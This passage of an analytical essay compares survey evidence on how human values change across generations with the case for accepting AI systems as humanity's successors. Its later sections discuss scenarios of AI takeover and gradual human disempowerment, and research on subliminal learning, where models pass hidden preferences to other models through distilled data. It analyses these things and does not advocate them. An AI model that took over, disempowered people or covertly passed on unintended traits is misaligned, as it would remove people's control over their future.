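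Gabora's point does affect how we should read a weak parent-child correlation. In Bisin and Verdier's model, every child copies somebody exactly. With d at 0.2, the correlation between children and their own parents is only .20, but between children and the people they copied it is 1. The first correlation is low because children copied other people's parents, not because values were lost or garbled between generations.

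## How stable are the values of real societies?

If each generation only copied the values of the one before, a population would keep the same mix of values until something disturbed it. Researchers have asked the same questions in several surveys for 30 to 50 years, long enough to see how often that happens. Some values have barely changed in that time, while approval of same-sex marriage in the United States rose by 44 percentage points in 26 years. Researchers disagree about how stable societies are partly because they use the word "stable" in three senses.

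### Average, spread and ranking

The average of a society's values may stay the same, so the typical person is as religious or tolerant as before. The spread may stay the same, so people disagree as much as before. Or the society's rank among other societies may stay the same, so a country that was more religious than its neighbours still is, even if all of them have become less religious.

Suppose the average approval of divorce in three countries is 40, 50 and 60 on a 100-point scale, and a generation later it is 60, 75 and 90. The ranking hasn't changed, and the two sets of averages correlate at 1. But every country has moved by at least 20 points, and the gap between the lowest and the highest has grown from 20 to 30. The correlation doesn't measure a shift that affects every country, just as a parent-child correlation doesn't measure one that affects every child.

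The best-known claim that cultures persist is about how societies rank relative to one another. Inglehart and Baker, in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, used three waves of the World Values Survey, covering 65 societies, to test whether economic development changes basic values. They found both "massive cultural change" and the persistence of distinctive traditions. Inglehart and Welzel (2012), in *Value Change and the Persistence of Cultural Traditions*, conclude that both sides are right in the old dispute over whether development transforms cultures or cultures endure. The two positions are compatible if the first is about societies' average values and the second is about their relative ranking.

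Inglehart had found that two dimensions, one of which runs from traditional to secular values, account for over half of the differences between countries on more than 20 measures of basic values. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) reports that the same two dimensions appeared again in a later wave with 23 more countries. The same values therefore tend to go together in different samples of countries. This doesn't show that each country's values are stable, because a country could have moved far along either dimension between the two waves.

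Even the ranking of two countries can reverse. When the World Values Survey first asked Australians which qualities children should learn, 39 percent chose obedience, compared with 32 percent of Pakistanis in their first survey. In the most recent surveys the figures were 18 percent in Australia and 49 percent in Pakistan.

A ranking only compares a society with its contemporaries. To see whether the society's young people hold the same values as their elders, we have to look at the average and spread of those values.

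### Values that have barely moved

Schwartz and Bardi, in *Value hierarchies across cultures* (2001), found that in 83 percent of their samples, the ranking of basic values correlated at .80 or more with a common worldwide ranking. They attribute the common ranking to what any society needs to function. If they are right, the ranking should also survive from one generation to the next, because those needs don't go away. This is an inference, because their evidence compares places rather than times.

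A correlation of .80 also leaves room for changes that would be large for the people living through them. If a society ranked ten values and then moved the most important one to sixth place, keeping the others in the same order, the new ranking would still have a rank correlation of .82 with the old one.

Repeated measurement is a better test. The European Social Survey (2023) includes Schwartz's ten values in its core questionnaire, so researchers can ask a new sample the same questions in each round and track both the average and the spread. The overlaps between age groups mentioned at the start give a rough idea of the size of the differences. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average overlap of 96 percent corresponds to a gap of about 0.1 standard deviations, and the 65 percent overlap for stimulation to about 0.9, though some of that larger gap is probably due to age.

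The record for Americans is much longer, because the General Social Survey has interviewed national samples since 1972. *A New Compendium of Trends in the General Social Survey, 1972–2018* (Hout, 2020) examined 276 of the survey's repeated measures. Several hardly changed, including general happiness, belief in life after death, and views on whether people get ahead by luck or hard work. For these, over 99 percent of the variance was within groups of people born at about the same time and interviewed in the same year, so a group's average typically differed from the overall average by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

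Disagreement among citizens of the same country has no general trend either. On 40 questions that the World Values Survey asked in all seven waves between 1981 and 2022, it grew in some countries and shrank in others. It seems to have grown in the United States. In data from the American National Election Studies, groups of like-minded citizens moved further apart on political issues between 1988 and 2024, mostly between 2008 and 2020.

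### Values that have moved a long way

Opinions about homosexuality show how fast an average can change. Gallup (2026) reports that support for legal same-sex marriage among American adults rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 71 percent in 2022, a rate of 42 points per 25-year generation. The share who considered same-sex relations morally acceptable rose from 40 percent in 2001 to 71 percent in 2022.

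Since then both figures have fallen. Support for same-sex marriage was 69 percent in 2024 and has slipped slightly each year since. Moral acceptance dropped to 64 percent in 2023, and Fortune (2026) gives the latest figure as 62 percent. A single low reading could be chance, since the yearly figures from Gallup (2025) include an earlier dip from 67 to 63 percent that reversed within two years, but four in a row are harder to dismiss. Gallup attributes the decline in support largely to Republicans, so Americans have also become more divided.

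Views of gender roles changed more gradually. Hout found that among Americans born between about 1900 and the mid-1960s, each cohort was more likely than the one before it to reject separate roles for men and women. The trend stalled among people born later. Tolerance of speech by atheists, communists and militarists followed a similar pattern.

Such changes are common. Across 283 measures in the General Social Survey, Americans born in the 1980s and 1990s were more liberal than those born before 1930 on 60 percent and more conservative on 5 percent. Another 29 percent had no political lean, and 6 percent showed no change between cohorts. With samples this large, even small differences count as change, but random drift would have produced about as many conservative shifts as liberal ones.

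Elsewhere, the direction of change varies more. In the World Values Survey, differences between countries' averages grew on 27 of the 40 questions. They grew most on whether homosexuality is justifiable, where the standard deviation of the country averages rose by 141 percent from the first wave to the last. For euthanasia, it rose by 61 percent. On the questions where countries diverged most, Europe, the Americas and Oceania became steadily more permissive, while the averages for Asia and Africa stayed much the same. The differences grew most clearly in the first five waves and more slowly after that.

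An average for a whole continent can hide changes in particular places. Between 2000 and about 2020, approval of homosexuality on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Canada stayed ahead, and the gap between them grew by half. Whether this counts as stability or rapid change depends on which of the three meanings of stability one uses.

Ordinary manners have loosened too. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* covers 150 norms for behavior in daily situations, using answers from 25,422 people in 90 societies.

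### How much can turnover explain?

A society's average can change without anyone changing their mind. Older people die, younger people with different values reach adulthood, and the average moves. Sociologists call this cohort replacement. Its yearly effect is

change in the average = share of adults replaced × (newcomers' average - average of those they replace)

If 2 percent of adults are replaced each year and the newcomers are half a standard deviation away from the people they replace, the average moves by 0.01 standard deviations a year, or a quarter of a standard deviation in 25 years. That would raise one side's share of opinion on a question from 50 percent to about 60 percent.

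Cohort replacement changes a society's average views slowly, and it continues for decades after young people's views have stopped changing, because the older cohorts take that long to die. When views on gender roles stalled among Americans born after the mid-1960s, the national average had not yet caught up with theirs.

The same formula, run backwards, gives how large the gap in support between newcomers and the people they replace would have to be for turnover alone to produce a change. The last column of the table lists this gap, assuming that 2 percent of adults are replaced each year.

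| Change | Observed change | Adults replaced | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No religion, Britain, 1983 to 2013 | +19 points | 60% | 32 points |
| Same-sex relations acceptable, US, 2001 to 2022 | +31 points | 42% | 74 points |
| Support for same-sex marriage, US, 1996 to 2022 | +44 points | 52% | 85 points |
| Support for legal marijuana, US, 2006 to 2018 | +29 points | 24% | 121 points |
| Same-sex relations acceptable, US, 2022 to 2023 | -7 points | 2% | 350 points |

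A gap of 32 points between young adults and people in their eighties is believable. A gap of 85 points would mean that nearly all the newcomers supported same-sex marriage and nearly all the people who died opposed it. The gaps in the last two rows are impossible, because no gap can exceed 100 points. Many Americans must have changed their minds about marijuana and homosexuality, and some of them have recently changed back. The fall in moral acceptance from 71 to 62 percent is about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the earlier example, turnover would take 25 years to produce a change that large.

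This seems to conflict with Hout's conclusion that Americans came to accept sexual minorities mainly through cohort replacement. He agrees about marijuana, where he found mostly change within cohorts. For homosexuality, part of the conflict arises because he compared how much of the variation in answers is associated with year of birth and how much with year of interview. His cohorts run from people born before 1902 to people born after 1991, while the marriage question was first asked in 1988. Generations that far apart can differ greatly even if everyone alive is also changing their views in the same direction. His method measures how much the cohorts differ, rather than how much of a 26-year rise those differences explain.

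On most subjects, cohorts seem to matter more than events. Cohort differences exceeded the trend over time on 69 percent of Hout's measures. Vaisey (2023), in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, attributes about 85 percent of the change in opinion on interracial marriage to cohort replacement. In 1972 over 40 percent of American adults supported a law against such marriages, and three decades later so few did that the question was dropped from the survey.

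No survey can fully separate the effects of age, generation and historical period, because a person's age is the year of the interview minus the year of birth. All of these estimates therefore depend on an assumption about one of the three. Davis (2010), in *A Rough and Ready Approach to Aging and Cohort Replacement*, tested 178 items and concluded that ageing seldom affects attitudes, which would make it safer to interpret differences between age groups as generational.

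The two processes can also have opposite effects. Davis (2011), in *A Generation of Attitude Trends among U.S. Householders*, compared 43 attitudes in 1972–76 and 2006–08. Cohort replacement and rising education made Americans more liberal, while events over the period made them slightly more conservative. An average may therefore stay steady only because two changes cancel out.

### Do adults change their minds?

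Interviewing the same people several times gives more direct evidence. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey 2020) used 183 items from General Social Survey panels run between 2006 and 2014, which interviewed each person three times, two years apart.

When someone's second answer differs from their first, their method compares the third answer with both. If the person has really changed their mind, the third answer should match the second. If the second answer was a slip or a passing mood, the third is as likely to match the first as the second.

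For example, 2,259 people said in each of three interviews whether a woman who becomes pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of them switched answers. If nobody had really changed their mind, about half of the switchers, or 129, would have repeated the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. If switchers who really changed their minds always repeat their new answer, and the other switchers do so half the time, the estimate is 37 people, or 1.6 percent.

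By the authors' count, most items showed lasting change in less than 1 percent of people, and no item showed it in more than 5 percent. There was no sign of lasting change on 75 of the 183 items, including many about abortion, race, gender and civil liberties. On some items, the people who changed were mostly young. For instance, on whether most people can be trusted, the evidence of lasting change disappeared after age 30. Cohort replacement depends on this pattern, because a generation can carry its values forward only if its members stop changing them.

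All six questions about gay rights were exceptions and showed signs of lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that intense public attention made people more willing than usual to revise their views. This agrees with the arithmetic above and may also explain why such changes could later reverse.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the exercise with a different statistical method and treated each panel separately, giving 536 sets of answers. A model in which people have a fixed tendency and depart from it only temporarily fitted best in 71 percent of them. A model with lasting changes fitted best in 16 percent, and the rest were inconclusive. The evidence favoured lasting change in every panel for only three items: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. People who buy a gun tend to keep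 it, so the gun result is some evidence that the method works.

These results support cohort replacement as the usual way that values change, but the low rate of individual change is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If 1 to 2 percent of people changed permanently every two years, all in the same direction, the total would reach 12 to 25 points in 25 years, more than the 10 points that turnover produced in the earlier example. Individual change has a negligible effect on the average only if people move in both directions, as they often do.

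The 2020 method also cannot detect a shift that moves everybody equally. The 2021 study partly fills this gap, because a model with no change in the average fitted acceptably in 83 percent of cases. But each panel covered only four years. A trend of 0.01 standard deviations a year would move the average by only 0.04 in that time, which could easily go undetected in a sample of about a thousand people.

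Later work gives individual change a somewhat larger role. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) reports strong evidence that people change in lasting ways over their lives, although these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. Vaisey concluded in 2023 that most cultural change, but not all, comes from cohort replacement, and that high-profile issues can be exceptions.

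### Religion in Britain

Religion is the clearest case of a value that parents strongly influence but that has still declined for a century. Crockett and Voas, in *Generations of decline* (2006), concluded that the fall in British religion was overwhelmingly generational, with no special role for the Second World War or the 1960s. Affiliation, church attendance and belief all declined from one generation to the next at nearly the same rate, and Britons did not, on the whole, become more religious as they aged. Some adults become more observant, according to an article in The Conversation, but others leave and balance them out.

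Religion has declined in Britain because religious parents have passed on only about half of their religiosity, while parents without a religion have almost always raised children without one.

To see where this leads, treat each family as having one parent and each person as either religious or not. Say that 50 percent of religious parents' children are religious, and take "almost always" to mean that 5 percent of other parents' children are. Then

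religious share of children = 0.50 × religious share of parents + 0.05 × non-religious share of parents

According to Woodhead, a sociologist of religion, about 60 percent of Britons over 40 reported a religion in the mid-2010s. If 60 percent of parents are religious, 30 percent of all children would be religious with religious parents and 2 percent would be religious with non-religious parents, for a total of 32 percent. The table continues the calculation and adds a version in which nobody from a non-religious family becomes religious.

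| | Religious, with 5% joining | Religious, with nobody joining |
|---|---|---|
| Starting generation | 60% | 60% |
| Children | 32% | 30% |
| Grandchildren | 19% | 15% |
| Long run | 9% | 0% |

In the first generation, 32 percent of children differ from their parent, with 30 percent leaving religion and only 2 percent joining. If equal numbers had left and joined, the same amount of disagreement within families would not have changed the religious share of the population. Movement between the two American parties was nearly equal in this way in 1965.

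In this example, a child with a religious parent is ten times as likely to be religious as a child without one, and the parent-child correlation is about .47, which is high for research on values. The religious share of the population still almost halves, so strong resemblance within families does not prevent religion from declining.

The influences on children outside the home must be a good deal less religious than the adult population as a whole. If religious parents had no influence and their children copied adults at random from this population, 60 percent of the children would pick up a religion. Religious parents actually keep only 50 percent of their children.

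Recent figures can test the prediction, since people under 40 are roughly one generation younger than people over 40. Woodhead found that just over 40 percent of Britons under 40 reported a religion, well above the predicted 32 percent. When she left out members of non-Christian faiths, the figure was one-third, close to the prediction. Immigration probably explains most of the difference. Crockett and Voas found that ethnic minority immigrants were far more religious than the white population, although their British-born children moved away from religion almost as fast as white children did. Religious Britons as a whole had no more children than others, so family size did not raise the religious share of the population.

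The prediction for grandchildren can't be checked properly yet, but the early signs suggest a slower fall. *Non-religion is the new normal*, a page published by Humanists UK, which campaigns for non-religious people, cites an analysis of the British Social Attitudes survey in which six in ten under-35s have no religion, hardly more than the figure Woodhead reported for under-40s. The age bands differ, and continuing immigration could be hiding a further decline among families who have lived in Britain longer. The sociologist David Voas, whom the page quotes, still sees each generation as less religious than the one before and calls the trend "quiet quitting".

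The share of people with no religion in the country as a whole rose from 31.4 percent in 1983 to 50.6 percent in 2013, or about 16 points per generation. This is much slower than the change between parents and children, where the religious share nearly halves, because several generations are alive at once and only the youngest is new. The United States started out more religious, but Voas and Chaves found the same pattern there, with each cohort less religious than the one before.

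### Which values held and which moved

The table converts changes in percentages into approximate standard deviations by assuming that opinions follow a bell curve and that people say yes when their opinion falls above a fixed point on it. It scales changes over two or three decades to a 25-year generation and leaves shorter ones unscaled.

| Value or attitude | Place and period | Result |
|---|---|---|
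| Order of the ten basic values | Many countries, compared at one time | Held: 83% of samples correlate at .80 or more with the common order |
| Happiness, belief in an afterlife, luck or hard work | US, 1972 to 2018 | Held: groups typically within 0.1 standard deviations of the overall average |
| Spread of values within countries | World Values Survey, 1981 to 2022 | No general trend: up in some countries, down in others |
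| Traditional gender roles | US, 1972 to 2018 | Moved with each cohort born up to the mid-1960s, then stalled |
| Having no religion | Britain, 1983 to 2013 | Moved: +16 points per generation (0.4 standard deviations) |
| Moral acceptance of same-sex relations | US, 2001 to 2022 | Moved: +37 points per generation (1.0) |
| The same | US, 2022 to 2026 | Moved back: -9 points in four years (0.25) |
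| Support for same-sex marriage | US, 1996 to 2022 | Moved: +42 points per generation (1.1) |
| Support for legal marijuana | US, 2006 to 2018 | Moved: +29 points in 12 years (0.7) |
| Differences between countries over homosexuality | World Values Survey, 1981 to 2022 | Widened: standard deviation of country averages up 141% |

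## Does the comparison with children carry over to AI successors?

The economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson thinks people should treat advanced AI systems as their descendants. In his 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he argues that fighting them because they seem strange would be an evolutionary mistake. Others who welcome AI successors argue that since most of us think it is good for children to grow up and pursue their own goals, as long as they do so peacefully and lawfully, we should let AI systems do the same.

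The comparison combines two arguments. The acceptance argument is that parents accept children who reject their values, so people should accept AI successors who do the same. The drift argument is that every generation's values differ from the last generation's without catastrophe, so AI successors with new values would not be unusual.

Weak parent-child correlations can support only the acceptance argument. They show that children often differ from their own parents. They are no evidence that a whole generation differs from the one before, because individual children can differ from their parents while their generation as a whole holds the same mix of values as the last.

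### Accepting children who differ

Hanson bases the acceptance argument on evolution. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he writes that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulge descendants who differ from them. He thinks future AI systems deserve the same indulgence because they don't exist yet and so can't be rivals.

Hanson counts one thing as a "descendant" of another if the other caused it to exist and it resembles the other, including in its tendency to produce more things like itself. People now pass on much of their behaviour through culture, so an AI system that takes up human culture and passes it to the systems it helps build would count as our descendant. So would a computer virus or a novel that inspires other novels. Because the definition is so broad, Hanson also ranks descendants, and he considers those most worth indulging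 that inherit more of our features, need our support most, do least harm to other descendants and are most likely to spread. His argument therefore depends on how much of our values AI systems inherit and whether they would harm people, and his critics dispute both.

Readers of the essay also objected that people love particular children and feel attached to creatures with human experiences, and that few care about descendants as such. Calling AIs descendants doesn't make people feel the same attachment to them. Evidence about families can't settle this, because it covers only human children.

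The family evidence also supports the acceptance argument less than the low correlations suggest. A correlation measures how much children differ from their parents, not how the parents feel about it. Most of the American students interviewed in 1965 didn't report an important disagreement with their parents, so many parents may not have noticed the differences they seemed to accept. Parents who pay for a religious school clearly care how their children turn out.

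The children in these studies also stayed close to the society around them. Swiss children's value profiles, for example, were closer to the national average than to their own parents' profiles. A child who rejects their parents' politics usually adopts views that many other adults already hold, and the parents' views survive in other families. Parents have therefore had practice accepting children whose values differ from their own but are still within the existing human range, which is weak evidence about how people should respond to AI successors whose values fall outside it.

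### Every generation departs from the last

Hanson makes the drift argument in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*. He assumes that culture can change people a great deal, that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, our descendants would soon have very different values even without AI. At fifty times today's rate, a change that now takes a generation of 25 years would take six months. Hanson (2012) had already argued, in a comment on the paper *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, that as change speeds up, older people increasingly share their lives with younger, more powerful generations whose values they dislike.

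Hanson has since used the argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In Hanson's paraphrase, they claim that nobody can predict from an AI system's training what it will want once it is far more powerful. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replies that the same reasoning would count against any descendants changed by training or natural selection, including human ones.

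Surveys partly support the drift argument, because some values change between generations and others don't. American support for same-sex marriage rose by more than a standard deviation per generation, and each British cohort was less religious than the one before. But Americans' happiness and belief in an afterlife barely changed in almost fifty years. No survey covers the 100,000 years that Hanson has in mind.

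Even where values do change, the change may not be harmless. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, supposes that human values would drift, without any AI, until the future was worthless by our standards. He thinks this would be a reason to try harder to influence the future. Almost any creature is glad to have the values it has, so the fact that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like themselves doesn't show that such drift is harmless. Beings that wanted as much suffering as possible would also be glad that we hadn't changed their values.

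Carlsmith prefers to ask whether the Greeks would, after careful thought, be glad of the change in values. Aristotle might have come to agree that slavery was wrong, in which case preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning drives most changes in values, so he can't defend them this way. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, a reply to Hanson, also notes that earlier humans would not endorse the drift away from their values. The drift argument therefore gives people who fear AI successors a reason to worry about human descendants too, but little reason to stop worrying about AI.

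Hanson also distinguishes ordinary drift from the most dramatic AI scenario, in which a single system suddenly improves itself and takes over. That change would be much faster, and it would come from one AI rather than a whole world of them, which he thinks makes human property rights less likely to survive. The number of separate minds also matters in less dramatic scenarios, because it affects whether their differences cancel out.

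### Why many separate children are steadier than many copies

In the earlier model of a stable population, children's values deviated from what their parents' values predicted, with a standard deviation of about 17 points on a 100-point scale. The population's average hardly moved because deviations above the prediction balanced those below it. For an AI system, a deviation is the gap between the values its developers aimed for and the values it ends up with.

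How well deviations cancel depends on how many newcomers there are (n) and on the correlation between any two newcomers' deviations (c):

variance of the average deviation = variance of one deviation × (c + (1 - c)/n)

To see what c means, imagine raising the same generation many times. If two children end up above the prediction in the same reruns, their deviations are correlated.

With a standard deviation of 17 points, the variance of one deviation is 289. For a thousand independent children, c is 0, so the average has a variance of 289/1,000, or 0.289, and a standard deviation of about half a point. For a thousand copies of one model with the same deviation, c is 1 and the variance stays at 289, so the average is typically off by 17 points, as it would be for a single copy.

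| Correlation between deviations (c) | Typical shift in the average, 1,000 newcomers | Typical shift, 1 million newcomers | Independent newcomers that would be as steady as the 1,000 | Spread of deviations among the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 points | 0.02 points | 1,000 | 17.0 points |
| .01 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 91 | 16.9 |
| .1 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 10 | 16.1 |
| .5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 2 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 1 | 0 |

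Even with a small correlation, the typical shift in the average stays above a minimum size, however many newcomers there are. When c is .1, the average of a million newcomers varies about as much as the average of a thousand, or of ten independent ones. The last column shows the effect on disagreement. The variance among the newcomers is the original variance times (1 - c), so a high correlation shifts the average and also removes much of the spread.

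Human deviations aren't fully independent either, because a war or a scandal affects everyone. In a large population, a correlation (c) of .01 would typically shift the average by 0.1 standard deviations per generation. The recent British move away from religion was a shift of 0.4 standard deviations, which would be typical if c were about .16. One shift can't establish the correlation, but these figures suggest that human populations are steady on some values because few influences push everyone the same way.

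AI systems have far fewer separate "parents" than children do. A company trains a model once and then runs many copies of it. The copies' answers differ because users ask for different things and the output is partly random, but these differences mostly cancel out over many conversations. A tilt from training doesn't cancel out, because every copy has it. For such tilts, n is the number of separately trained models, not the number of copies. With three models whose tilts are independent, the average would typically be about 10 points off, and with ten models, about 5. The shift would be larger if different companies' models tilted the same way.

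### How alike are different models?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. The study took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 language models. Software then converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored pairs of answers for similarity, from near 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones.

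Answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from OpenAI both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data or have learned from text that other models wrote, but couldn't check because companies keep the details of training secret.

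Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, partly using the original answers. They object that the study used pairs of answers to different requests as its baseline, and these have a similarity score of only about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will score much higher. Studies of families that compare whole value profiles face the same problem, because strangers from the same country also have similar profiles.

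For a fairer baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. Pairs chosen without regard to their ideas scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. So some of the similarity comes from shared ideas, but much of it comes from answering the same question.

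It is also unclear whether people's answers would be more varied than the models'. In a new sample of 15 recent models, 80.5 percent of metaphors about time mentioned a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online and gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

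Neither study measured c for values, and a text similarity of 0.8 can't replace it in the formula. To estimate c, researchers would have to ask many separately trained models about their values, subtract the answers that the developers intended or that humans give on average, and check whether the remaining differences lean the same way. Shared training data and learning from other models' text would both raise c, so it is probably well above zero, though how far above is unknown.

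*Artificial Hivemind* also bears on the spread of values. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings of answers, from 25 people per item, and compared them with the scores of reward models, which developers use during training to grade another model's answers. The scores matched human ratings less well where people's preferences differed. If developers train models towards a single idea of a good answer, the models may stay close to the human average but lose much of the disagreement around it.

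### What passes from one model to another

Hanson expects AI systems to help build better ones and to pass on the human traits they have inherited. Developers already use a method called distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate the output of a "teacher" model. Distillation can also pass on unintended traits.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) investigates a surprising effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A teacher model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any references to owls and trained a student model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often than before. This effect, called subliminal learning, also occurs with computer code and written reasoning.

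Blank and colleagues explain how numbers can carry a preference for an animal. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the model's internal calculations in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student model with the same starting point learns to reproduce those numbers by shifting its own calculations in nearly the same direction, which also makes it name cats. When the researchers reversed this shift in the student, more than half of the effect disappeared. Other models represent cats in other directions, which explains why the effect doesn't carry over between different models.

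The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappears when training adjusts the whole model instead of a small add-on (usually trained with LoRA). In one test, the untrained model named wolves 8.9 percent of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the student named them 50.4 percent of the time with the standing instructions used in training, but only 12.9 percent without them. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with the add-on method.

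Zhao and Zhong (2026) report in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes acquire a preference similar to the teacher's but not identical. A student's preference can also affect images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student to interpret text for an image generator, and the generator drew the student's favoured animal more often.

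Most of these experiments deliberately give the teacher a harmless preference. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that biases that arise naturally may transfer differently.

Current evidence suggests that subliminal learning is vertical transmission within one family of models. It could preserve a tilt when a company trains a new model on an older one's output, if the two share a starting point and the company uses the add-on method, but it shouldn't spread that tilt to competitors' models. Models can also learn visible habits from any text, including text written by another company's model. This doesn't require a shared starting point or the add-on method, so it could make different companies' models deviate together.

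### Shared bodies and slow turnover

Hanson reports that most people who responded to his essay feared AI successors more than human descendants because they expected humans to share more of their values, but couldn't explain why they expected this. Research on human populations suggests one reason. Genes seem to influence people's values, and the mix of genes in a large population hardly changes over a few decades. People also have similar bodies and needs, which may be why so many societies rank basic values in a similar order. These influences didn't prevent rapid changes in opinion about marriage or religion, but they act on every human generation and don't act on AI systems in the same way.

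Hanson expects social roles to have some of the same effect. According to Carlsmith, Hanson thinks that AI systems will think and act roughly like humans because developers will design them for jobs that humans now do, and that laws and social pressure will restrain AI systems as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson gives too little argument for either claim. A system can do a human job without having human values, and laws may not protect people if AI systems hold most of the power.

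AI models can also be replaced faster than people. In the earlier example of cohort replacement, newcomers who differed by half a standard deviation from the people they replaced moved the average by only 0.01 standard deviations a year. Suppose one AI model gives a tenth of all the moral advice people receive, and its developer replaces it overnight with a model that also differs by half a standard deviation. The average advice would immediately move by 0.05 standard deviations, as much as in five years of human turnover. If the model gave all the advice, the shift would equal fifty years of turnover.

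Children are born into a society where adults greatly outnumber them, so they learn mostly from people with the society's existing mix of values. AI systems might not be outnumbered in this way, because a company can create new copies as fast as it can pay for the computers to run them.

A company can also create far more copies of one AI model than of another. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to work at the AI company Anthropic, raised this point in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said human groups grow at similar rates, so even if the Amish have more children than their neighbours, this makes little difference over 50 or perhaps 100 years. In the earlier model of family size, larger families changed a population's average values most when children stayed close to their parents' values. Copies of an AI model stay closer to the original than any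 child does to a parent, so if companies copy some models far more than others, the average could change quickly.

### Does culture still need people?

Human involvement may have kept values steady. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Duvenaud and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they couldn't function without human participants. A custom that left everyone who followed it unable to work or raise children would have had trouble surviving. If AI systems can write, teach, trade and govern without people, customs that harm people in this way could survive.

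Duvenaud told Wiblin that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them as workers and soldiers. He expects that as AI systems exchange ideas mainly with one another, culture will change in a similar way. He thinks this could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

Critics reply that people would still own the wealth and choose what to read and watch, so AI-made culture would have to please them. They also doubt that owners and politicians with honest AI advisers would let themselves be removed. They think a more likely danger is that a few people would gain control over everyone else.

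Duvenaud compares human owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats had the land and the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to others. He admits that he has no conclusive argument and that people might keep a small share of the wealth indefinitely.

This dispute limits the drift argument, whichever side is right about the outcome. Past changes in human values happened in societies that needed people, so they are poor evidence about what would happen if a society no longer needed them.

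### What could keep AI successors close to human values

Developers train language models on text by a vast number of people. This resembles oblique transmission from a whole population and avoids the risk a child faces in learning from one eccentric teacher. If the writers' deviations from the average were independent, they would largely cancel out, leaving the model near the average writer. But people who publish a lot online aren't a random sample, so the average writer may differ from the average person, and every model trained on that text would share the same error.

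Training text also stops anchoring models to human values once AI systems write much of it. Later models would then learn partly from earlier ones, and an accidental shift in their average values could persist because nothing would correct it. A developer could avoid some of this by keeping older, human-written text in the training data, though that would tie new models to the values of the time when it was written.

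Developers can also correct models. A reader discussing Hanson's essay quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI systems to dogs. Breeders select against aggression and decide which dogs reproduce, so dogs haven't evolved to be selfish. Boudry considers AI systems domesticated in the same way, because humans still decide which ones to develop and release. Hanson doubts that people must get everything right at the start, because they may have a long period in which to reward good behaviour and respond to bad.

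AI companies have some means of correction that parents lack. A company can withdraw a bad model within days, whereas a human generation keeps its values for decades. The company may also be able to look inside a model for unwanted traits. Amjith and colleagues identified the hidden preference of nearly every student model in their experiments from its internal settings, including preferences that never appeared in the images.

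A mistaken correction spreads just as widely. Boudry gives the example of Google's image generator, which drew ethnically diverse Vikings because the company had pushed it too far towards political correctness. That mistake affected everyone who asked for a picture of Vikings, whereas a parent's similar mistake would affect one family.

It also matters whether developers can foresee what will go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream. In the same discussion, Falk Lieder disagrees. He argues that evolution gave people a rough detector for nutritious food, and that something new would predictably set it off. If AI training fails in similar ways, developers could anticipate many of the failures. Erich Grunewald answers that this argument may hold for ice cream but hardly for poetry, chess or monasticism, which are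 much further removed from anything natural selection rewarded.

Another reply is that AI systems need not act together. A reader of Carlsmith's essay points out that clever people could defeat everyone else if they united but don't see themselves as a group, and that even copies of one model might not cooperate. A lack of cooperation would make a coordinated takeover harder, but it would do less to keep values steady, because copies with the same bias will push in the same direction even without coordinating.

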